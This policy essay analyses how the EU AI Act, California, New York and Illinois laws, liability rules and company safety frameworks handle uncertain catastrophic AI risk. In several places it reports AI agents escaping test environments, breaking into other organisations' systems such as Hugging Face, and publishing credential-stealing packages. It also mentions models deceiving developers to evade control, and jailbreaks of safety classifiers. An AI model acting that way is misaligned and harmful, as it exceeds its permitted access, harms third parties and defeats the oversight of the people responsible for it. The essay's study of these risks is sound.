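Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The article doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

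The Commission appointed independent experts to work out the details with industry and civil society. Their *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter on safety and security that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers. The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Companies that don't sign have to comply in some other way.

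A signatory first writes a framework for assessing its models. For each model, it must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and look for other systemic risks. It then develops scenarios, runs tests, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a figure or a rating, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact, so a signatory can complete the assessment even without a defensible number.

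The company then has to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It does this with risk tiers, which it defines mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company also has to add a safety margin in case testers missed some of what the model can do, the model improves after the tests, or users get round the safeguards.

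In an invented example, a company sets its biological risk tier to start when a model raises novices' success rate in a dangerous laboratory procedure by 15 percentage points. In its trial, 20% of novices succeed without the model and 30% with it, a difference of 10 points, which is below the tier. But the company knows that its earlier tests underestimated models by as much as 6 points, so it adds 6 as a safety margin. The total of 16 puts the model in the tier, so the company needs stronger safeguards than it had planned. The margin serves a similar purpose to the toxicologists' factor of 100, but the Code doesn't prescribe a figure for it.

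If the risk isn't acceptable, or soon won't be, the company may not simply go ahead with developing, using or selling the model. It has to withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. For instance, it might filter dangerous requests or open the model only to vetted users at first.

The weak point is that the company chooses the tiers, the margin and the criteria for acceptance. In the example, it could have set the tier at 30 points and released the model without the extra safeguards. Steel's version of the precautionary principle has the same gap, because someone has to choose the safety target before applying the rule. To limit this freedom, the Code requires the company to justify its choices to the AI Office in a report on each model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them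 unacceptable. Independent evaluators must also examine the model unless an exception applies.

But the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. The company must submit it by the time the model goes on sale, and may sometimes send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. An AI company therefore decides for itself whether its model is safe enough to release and then has to defend its reasoning, whereas the maker of a new medicine needs a regulator's approval first.

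The test for acceptance also leaves out the model's benefits. A recital encourages companies to develop safeguards that block help with biological weapons without making the model much less useful for medicine, so the drafters did consider the drawbacks of excessive caution. But a company that followed the test literally would make a count closer to the narrow one in the release example than to the wide one.

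### What is precautionary about the Act

The AI Act doesn't name the precautionary principle in its articles or recitals, but the Code does. In recital (g), signatories recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment" of a systemic risk. From this they conclude only that companies should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. A company therefore can't ignore a danger merely because its present model isn't quite capable of causing it.

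The Act is nevertheless precautionary in substance, because it imposes duties to guard against unproven dangers from AI models. Ordinary product law also imposes duties before anyone is hurt, but for known dangers, such as small parts in toys. The Act's threshold rests on two uncertain inferences, from compute to capability and from capability to danger.

An EU court might ask whether this is more than the "purely hypothetical" risk that the judges excluded in the case about antibiotics in animal feed. The best answer is that the initial burden is fairly light, because crossing the compute threshold leads to testing and reporting. To restrict a model or take it off the market, the Commission needs reasons specific to that model. This roughly follows Randall's suggestion that an order to run tests needs less evidence than a ban.

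Article 1 commits the Act to "a high level of protection of health, safety, and fundamental rights" against harmful effects of AI in the Union, alongside improving the internal market and supporting innovation. The protective aim gives the 10²⁵ threshold its purpose and providers a basis for deciding what to test for. Precaution allows the Commission to demand an evaluation without first establishing that a model threatens someone's health or rights. This matters because the evaluation is usually how anyone would discover such a threat.

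The Act's legal basis complicates this a little. The EU adopted it mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to support the internal market. One reason for the Act was to spare companies from facing up to 27 different sets of AI rules, which has nothing to do with preventing harm. However, Article 114 also requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection when its proposals concern health or safety. Article 191, the treaty provision that names precaution, is about the environment, and the EU didn't rely on it for the Act. If precaution binds the EU institutions when they apply the Act, it does so as the general principle that EU judges derived from the institutions' responsibility to protect people. This favours the grounded view, at least about legal force.

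The mandate protects people in the EU as a group. It creates no obligation to someone in Brazil whom the same model endangers, although a moral duty to prevent harm would cover her equally. It also gives a European victim little control over enforcement, since the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on the models, but people who use them still depend on the Commission to act.

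### Is it too cautious?

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, criticises the Act in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024). The paper traces the Act to the precautionary principle in the EU treaties, and warns that the principle can distort priorities, excuse protectionism and stifle innovation. It also argues that the EU's approach to managing risk suits older AI systems, which analyse large data sets for a fixed purpose, but not generative models, which people can use for almost anything. It favours rules for particular applications instead.

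The objection applies most strongly to the parts of the Act that sort AI systems by their intended use. The rules for general-purpose models don't do this, and legislators added them because the original categories fitted such models badly. Rules for applications would also miss some dangers. Regulators of medical and recruitment software could do their jobs perfectly and still not prevent an AI agent from breaking out of a test and attacking another company, because that isn't an application anyone chose.

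Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, offer a better reply to the charge that the EU is regulating what it doesn't understand. They argue that when risks are poorly understood and change quickly, regulators should start with broad principles, watch closely how companies comply, and write more specific rules as they learn. A detailed rule might require a test that becomes obsolete within a year. Article 55 mostly sets broad principles, and the Code lets companies use different methods if they are at least as safe. This flexibility limits the damage that a mistaken precautionary regulation can do.

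Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions their argument depends on, and two of these are in tension. They assume that companies are best placed to devise safety practices, but also that companies' incentives don't match the public interest. Broad principles then leave important choices to companies that have a motive to choose badly, so the approach depends on oversight. For this reason, they want governments to build regulatory expertise urgently. The EU has begun to do so. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement, and the AI Office has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser.

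Critics are right that caution has drawbacks that the AI Office will rarely see. If a company delays a useful model in Europe because it can't tell what the AI Office will accept, the delay isn't reported as a serious incident. The compute threshold will make this problem worse unless the Commission raises it as ordinary models begin to exceed it.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

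Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and how the developers monitor models in use. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. It covered transparency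 and copyright, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

The Commission sharpened its language after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

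Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

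In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not fined anyone under these rules, or restricted or recalled a model. So far the Act has produced questions and paperwork, which matter because regulators can't act on dangers they don't know about. It's too early to tell whether the Commission would take a leading model off the market on incomplete evidence.

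### Models that never go on sale

The case against OpenAI and Anthropic may fail, whatever the evidence, because of the Act's scope. Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before sale, so it may not apply at all to an incident in a company's test environment. He finds that the EU's law on online platforms doesn't help much either, because it covers a model only when the model is part of a regulated service.

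The Act's text gives him good support. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) likewise exempts research, testing and development before sale. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an agent that escaped by accident well.

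An unnamed Commission official told reporters that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that they would become applicable if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This might allow the Commission to punish a company for an escape. The timing is poor for a precaution, because the duties to assess and contain a model are most useful before it escapes. The prospect of a fine would still give companies some reason to take care earlier.

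A stronger argument relies on Article 55 itself, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development* as well as its sale and use. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, some authors conclude that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, even though the rules can't be enforced until it launches. This reading would cover most testing of future products, but not a model that a company never means to sell, such as the internal OpenAI model that played the main part in the attack on Hugging Face.

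Recital 97 exempts a provider's own model from the obligations if the provider uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, and if people's rights aren't affected. A company that used an internal model to build the products it sells in Europe might not meet those conditions. No court has ruled on any of this, and a recital can guide the reading of an article but can't override it.

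The reporting duty also has a gap, because legislators wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems and never adapted it to models. It covers deaths, serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers tend to read "property" as physical objects, so breaking into a company's computers might not count. The Commission's guidelines and the Code both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document is binding. The Code's signatories promise to report such a breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if they only suspect that it was the cause. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but not about an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of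 packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

### Would a general duty close the gap?

If the EU required every developer to take reasonable steps to prevent its models from seriously harming others, it would no longer matter whether a model was for sale. The people to whom Szentkirályi thinks a company owes due care are in just as much danger if it has no customers. By comparison, the Act's focus on the market looks arbitrary as a way to keep people safe, though it makes sense for a law meant to harmonise trade.

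A duty to prevent harm would close the gap in coverage, but it would still need precaution, because a company could otherwise reply that nobody had shown its internal model to be dangerous. The obvious remedy would be to extend the compute presumption to internal models, though the AI Office would also have to know that such a model existed. The Institute for Law & AI suggests extending incident reporting to purely internal models when a substantial effect in the EU is foreseeable, and clarifying whether companies must report near misses. It also suggests that companies that report might be protected from sanctions, as aviation regulators protect pilots.

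However, the EU might lack the power to impose the duty. In 2000, the Court of Justice annulled a directive against tobacco advertising because much of it did too little for the internal market to justify using the predecessor of Article 114. A rule about models that nobody sells could face the same objection. Defenders of the rule could answer that attacks on European companies disrupt the market wherever the model is running. That seems plausible for cyberattacks but less so for other dangers. A moral duty can't give the EU a power it lacks, just as the precautionary principle couldn't give the Commission the power to withdraw slimming pills.

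Enforcement would also be difficult. The Commission has influence over OpenAI and Anthropic because they want to sell in Europe, but a developer with no European business would have little to lose by ignoring it. A duty covering a model that runs only inside a Californian company would be much easier to enforce under American law.

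## California and other American states: from a duty of care to a duty to disclose

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill centred on a duty to prevent harm. It would have covered a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release. The governor vetoed it, and a year later California settled for a law that mostly requires developers to publish safety plans and follow them. New York and Illinois then did much the same. The duty to prevent harm still exists in ordinary negligence law, which gives a fair idea of what such a duty achieves without precaution.

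### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, if that computing power cost more than $100 million. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
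- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before using the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, or releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would also have banned such use or release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm.

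The ban went further than the duty of care. A company that had taken due care, as Szentkirályi requires, would still have had to keep its model off the market if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

Even so, the bill did not shift the burden of proof. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and that no developer had to prove its model safe. In court, the state's attorney general would have had to show that the developer was careless or the risk unreasonable.

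California already had a general duty of this kind. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a later AI bill says that everyone is responsible for an injury that their want of ordinary care causes to someone else. Under that duty, a developer is liable only after someone has been injured. SB 1047 would mostly have let the state act earlier. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a developer before anyone was hurt, and could have sought a fine once a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety. These powers were precautionary, although the bill expressed them in the language of negligence. The fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for a later one.

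### The charge of imagined threats, and the veto

Opponents charged that the bill regulated imagined threats. Its critics included well-known researchers such as Fei-Fei Li, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The charge had some support in the findings, where the legislature claimed only that future AI "may also have the potential" to create novel threats. But a purely imagined danger would hardly have made a risk "unreasonable", so the ban on release already required some evidence. The charge is stronger against the protocols and annual audits, which every covered developer would have had to pay for whether or not its model was dangerous.

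In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, but he objected to the bill's design. He argued that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions. He wanted any Californian law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and contrasted SB 1047 with the bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks".

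Newsom accepted the permissive version of the precautionary principle and asked for a higher trigger, though it is hard to tell how much higher. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and complained that in the governor's view it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Wiener had a point, because if small models may be as dangerous as large ones, the remedy is to cover more models, which would have made the law more burdensome.

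A year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so his complaint about size can't have been decisive. Crossing the threshold now created a duty to report instead of a duty to prevent harm. The EU also attaches fairly mild duties to its compute threshold, but California's are milder still.

### SB 53 and the company's own promises

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human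 oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition leaves out some large harms. If a model told hackers exactly how to shut down a power grid, and 60 people died, SB 1047 would probably have treated that as critical harm. The same case seems to fall outside SB 53, because the model neither carried out the attack itself nor escaped anyone's control. The definition also covers only single incidents, so it excludes a model that contributes to thousands of deaths a few at a time.

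The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which describes their approach to matters such as setting danger thresholds, testing against them, reducing risks and using outside evaluators. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, so California learns about systems that the EU may not know about.

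SB 53 doesn't require the framework to be good. The company chooses its own danger thresholds, as under the EU's Code, but in California it doesn't have to justify them to a regulator. It can also loosen the framework later, as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore imposes a duty to disclose, but its duty to assess and reduce risk applies only on terms the company sets.

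The legislators evidently expected more of developers than disclosure. They wrote in the findings that AI systems might pose catastrophic risks unless companies developed them with "reasonable precaution", and that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". But findings explain a statute and impose no obligations. SB 53 kept part of the precautionary approach, because the state gathers information before a disaster, but left the duty to prevent one to existing law. Defenders of the standalone view can fairly cite it as a precautionary measure that binds developers without a new duty to prevent harm. However, it requires rather little of developers, and the legislators still justified it in the findings as a way to protect the public.

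Late amendments weakened SB 53 further. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they limited some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. An earlier version had also required audits from 2030, according to an earlier analysis by the same committee.

The change to the incident categories matters for cases like the break-in at Hugging Face. Under SB 53, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception. It is debatable whether the break-in met either definition. SB 1047 had a simpler category, which covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other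 than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Near misses are the best warning a regulator is likely to get, so it was a mistake to narrow the duty to report them.

### New York, Illinois and the question of who checks

New York first chose a duty to prevent harm and then gave it up. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) required large developers to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and barred them from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

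The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the deployment ban under "strict liability", meaning liability without fault. That label is half right, because a developer could have broken the ban despite taking care, but a court would still have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. That decision usually involves comparing the danger with the benefits and the available safeguards.

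The Act required safeguards against unreasonable risks of very large harms. When another person did the damage, it held the developer responsible only if that person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable. The AI Alliance, an industry group, objected that developers can't foresee every harm their products might be used for, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, but the Act didn't require them to. The group's other complaint, that the required protocol would create busywork and distract from real safety efforts, is harder to dismiss.

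Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she wrote that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replacement text, in a bill from the New York State Senate (2026), repeals the ban and the safeguards duty and copies most of SB 53. From January 2027, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator may add reporting requirements.

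Hochul's objection is serious, because "unreasonable risk" gives a company little idea what it has to do. But a legislature can make a duty more specific without repealing it, for example by telling a regulator to issue standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposed a similar approach for federal law, with agencies able to set minimum standards and enforce them. It also praised New York's original duties because they would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect it.

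Illinois revived SB 1047's audit requirement. Under SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

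The value of an audit depends on the standard the auditor applies. Under SB 1047, the auditor would have checked compliance with a section that included the duty of reasonable care. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the bill stood before signature, the auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The Illinois auditor can therefore catch a company that promises a test and skips it, but may have to give a favorable report to one that never promised the test.

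Two California measures of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern those who assess AI systems. SB 813 began as a plan for private organisations, known as MROs, to certify AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described such a scheme as one in which the attorney general approves an organisation after considering, among other things, how well its plan ensures that developers exercise "heightened care". AB 1405 began as a plan for a state register of AI auditors. As originally designed, both measures concern the assessment of harm and neither directly requires developers to prevent it, though a demanding certifier could make prevention a condition of certification. Early versions of SB 813 also offered certified developers some protection against injury claims, which would have made the certifier's standards very important.

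| Law | Duty to prevent harm | Duty to assess it | Duty to disclose | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Reasonable care, and a ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes, with audits | Yes | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| RAISE Act, first text (replaced 2026) | Safeguards, and a ban on unreasonably risky deployment | Yes | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
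| SB 53 (in force 2026) | Only what the company's framework promises | On the company's terms | Yes | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, amended (from 2027) | Only what the company's framework promises | On the company's terms | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Only what the company's framework promises | On the company's terms, with audits from 2028 | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million |

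Only the states' attorneys general can seek these penalties. New York and Illinois expressly deny injured people a right to sue under their Acts, according to Wilson Sonsini. In California, employees who work on catastrophic risk can sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. Anyone else has to rely on ordinary negligence law.

### How a negligence claim works

Suppose criminals use a model's instructions to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. If her family sues the developer, they have to establish a duty, a breach of it, causation and damage.

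The family must show that the developer had a duty to take reasonable care toward the patient. California courts presume that people owe this duty to anyone they might foreseeably injure, so the patient doesn't need to have been a customer. But judges can make exceptions, and they are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime.

Breach means the developer did less than a reasonable company would have done. Under a well-known test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a filter that would have blocked the instructions costs $2 million, and an attack would do $500 million of damage. If the chance of an attack is 1%, the expected loss is $5 million, so leaving out the filter was careless. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $500,000,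 so leaving it out was not careless. The test can't settle whether the developer was careless when honest experts disagree about which probability is right.

Juries don't have to use the formula, and many would think that a reasonable company takes a credible warning seriously even without a number. To that extent, negligence already includes some precaution. SB 53 may also help, because a company that has published a framework discussing attacks on hospitals can't easily claim it never foresaw one, and a broken promise is evidence of carelessness. Unfortunately, this also gives companies a reason to promise less.

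Causation is often the hardest part to prove. The family must show that the patient would probably have lived if the developer had been careful. If two rival models would have given the criminals the same instructions, the missing filter may have made no difference. The criminals' choice to act is another obstacle. New York's first RAISE Act dealt with this by requiring that the developer's activities be a "substantial factor" in the harm and the crime a "probable consequence" of them. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amended Act drops this wording. The change helps victims little, because the amended Act doesn't make developers liable for the harm anyway. Under a bill that its Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, California has barred defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

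Damage is easy to show when a patient has died, but not when a company has only exposed people to danger. Even if Steigleder is right that such a company wrongs those people, they would have no claim in most courts because they suffered no damage.

Negligence law works best for harms that are familiar, traceable and small enough for the company to pay for. If a danger is new, the company can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected it. If a harm is diffuse, like that from lead in petrol, no victim can prove what caused their own injury. And if a harm is very large, the company may be unable to pay the damages even if the victims win.

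### Making companies pay for harm

Many opponents of rules for frontier models would prefer a harm-centred approach, in which the state lets companies build what they like and makes them pay for the damage. This approach needs no compute threshold, so it covers the small, specialised models that worried Newsom, and it applies equally to models that a company never sells. Officials don't have to predict which capabilities will be dangerous. The developer, who knows the model best, decides which safeguards are worth the money.

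The approach is stronger with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts have long applied this rule to activities such as blasting with explosives. The patient's family would no longer have to prove a breach, so the developer would have to estimate the chance of an attack beforehand, instead of a jury doing so afterward, and would pay for being wrong. A company that expected to pay in full would have reason to investigate uncertain dangers and to hold back a model it didn't understand, even if no law mentioned precaution. This is a good argument that liability can achieve much of what precaution would for harms a company can afford, though the family would still have to prove causation.

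Liability deters too little when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. A safeguard that costs $200 million and halves the risk would prevent $1 billion in expected harm, but would reduce the company's expected loss by only $25 million. A company that thought only of its own money wouldn't buy it, however strict the liability. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is worst for the disasters that the frontier AI laws are about, including extinction, which would leave no one to sue.

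Compulsory insurance helps up to a point, because an insurer would inspect the company and charge more for carelessness. But the insurer would have to estimate the risk to set a price, and insurers too can run out of money. American nuclear power has had this problem since the 1950s. Reactor operators must carry insurance, and federal law caps what the industry pays after an accident. The government also licenses reactors before they run.

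In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a more ingenious solution, in which courts would add punitive damages when a company's carelessness causes a small harm but could have caused one too large for the company to pay for. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. In the hospital case, a jury might award $10 million for the death, and then much more because the same carelessness could have led to a $2 trillion disaster.

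This would restore some of the missing incentive, but only if smaller accidents come first and someone can estimate the larger risk from them. In the example, the company would never pay $1.95 billion of the expected harm, which is 195 times the award for the death, but the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. A jury that imposed them based on a plausible but unproven risk of catastrophe would be reasoning much like a precautionary regulator, but with less expertise and after the model had been in use for months or years.

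Liability therefore can't replace precaution for harms that would cost more than a company can pay. The company can still have a duty to prevent them, but the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to comply, so someone has to require the $200 million safeguard before the accident. SB 1047 would have let a court do that, while SB 53 and the laws modelled on it leave the decision to the company that would have to pay for the safeguard.

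## Safeguards that AI companies adopted as a precaution

Some AI companies have adopted safeguards before any law or accident forced them to. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 each restricted a model because they couldn't rule out that it was dangerous. The EU's duties on the most capable models hadn't yet taken effect and California hadn't passed SB 53, so these decisions are about the closest examples in AI of precaution without an enforceable duty.

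### How the companies' frameworks treat doubt

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. In these frameworks, both companies describe dangerous capabilities, such as helping people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. They test their models for these capabilities and apply stronger safeguards to any model that has one. Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), while OpenAI rates capabilities as "High" or "Critical".

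When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy called for precaution when tests were inconclusive. It required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold. Doubt therefore counted against the model, much as it does under the burden-shifting version of the precautionary principle. But doubt usually led to more safeguards, and the company had to hold the model back only if it couldn't put them in place.

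The first version of Anthropic's policy put a number on "sufficiently far". It called for tests to leave a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in a model's scale. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because its methods couldn't estimate such a margin with confidence, and asked its staff to argue the case for each model instead. This is more honest, but it leaves more to the judgement of a company that wants to release the model. By February 2026, Anthropic found it harder to rule out that its models could automate AI research, and conceded that ruling this out took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

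### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing the safeguards when its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. That model didn't need them, but Anthropic expected that later ones might. The company said its safety policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution". Read strictly, the policy may have required the safeguards anyway, since Anthropic hadn't shown that Opus 4 was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold.

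The safeguards dealt with misuse and theft. Anthropic installed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, tricks that work on many dangerous questions. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for such tricks.

The company used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the trained parameters. A thief who obtained the weights could run the model without any safeguards. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. If the weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and the limit were 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who had broken in would need 100 days to copy them, which would give the company time to notice.

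These measures were fairly proportionate. They did not target isolated facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic expected them to raise computing costs only moderately, though the classifiers would sometimes block harmless questions. The safeguards were also provisional, because the company could remove them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

About a week before the release, Anthropic changed its own ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal the weights and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the classifiers. In March, it had also dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one.

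*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the company for changing an earlier commitment. A reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken it, since the company had never concluded that Claude Opus 4 was past the threshold. Calling a safeguard precautionary can therefore also let a company put off any obligations that would follow from admitting that the danger is real.

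### OpenAI's "High" ratings in biology and hacking

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology. The company said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

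The test results were mixed. The model answered four of ten very hard biology questions from outside testers that depended on searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. It was better than OpenAI's other models at finding errors in published laboratory procedures, but worse than the median expert. Seven specialists each spent a few hours with a version that didn't refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could save people with laboratory experience days of research, but they found mistakes that could set such people back by months, and an undergraduate would still need practical skills.

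OpenAI chose not to wait because its earlier models had already been close to "High". Each improvement looked minor by itself, but enough of them would push a model over the threshold. This is a good argument, because a company that only compared each model with the previous one might never find a point at which to act. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, ran classifiers and monitors on its use, and prepared to act against users who broke the rules. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating as the kind of precaution that new technologies need.

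When OpenAI faced the same question about hacking, it had already been planning for some time as though each new model could reach "High". In February 2026 it gave that rating to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), all the severely harmful cyberattacks that OpenAI had studied required three skills: discovering advanced ways to exploit software flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale it up or avoid discovery. OpenAI chose a test for each skill. A model that fails any test probably can't reach "High", but one that passes all three might still fall short, because the tests are easier than real attacks. In the simulated networks, for example, no defenders were trying to stop the model.

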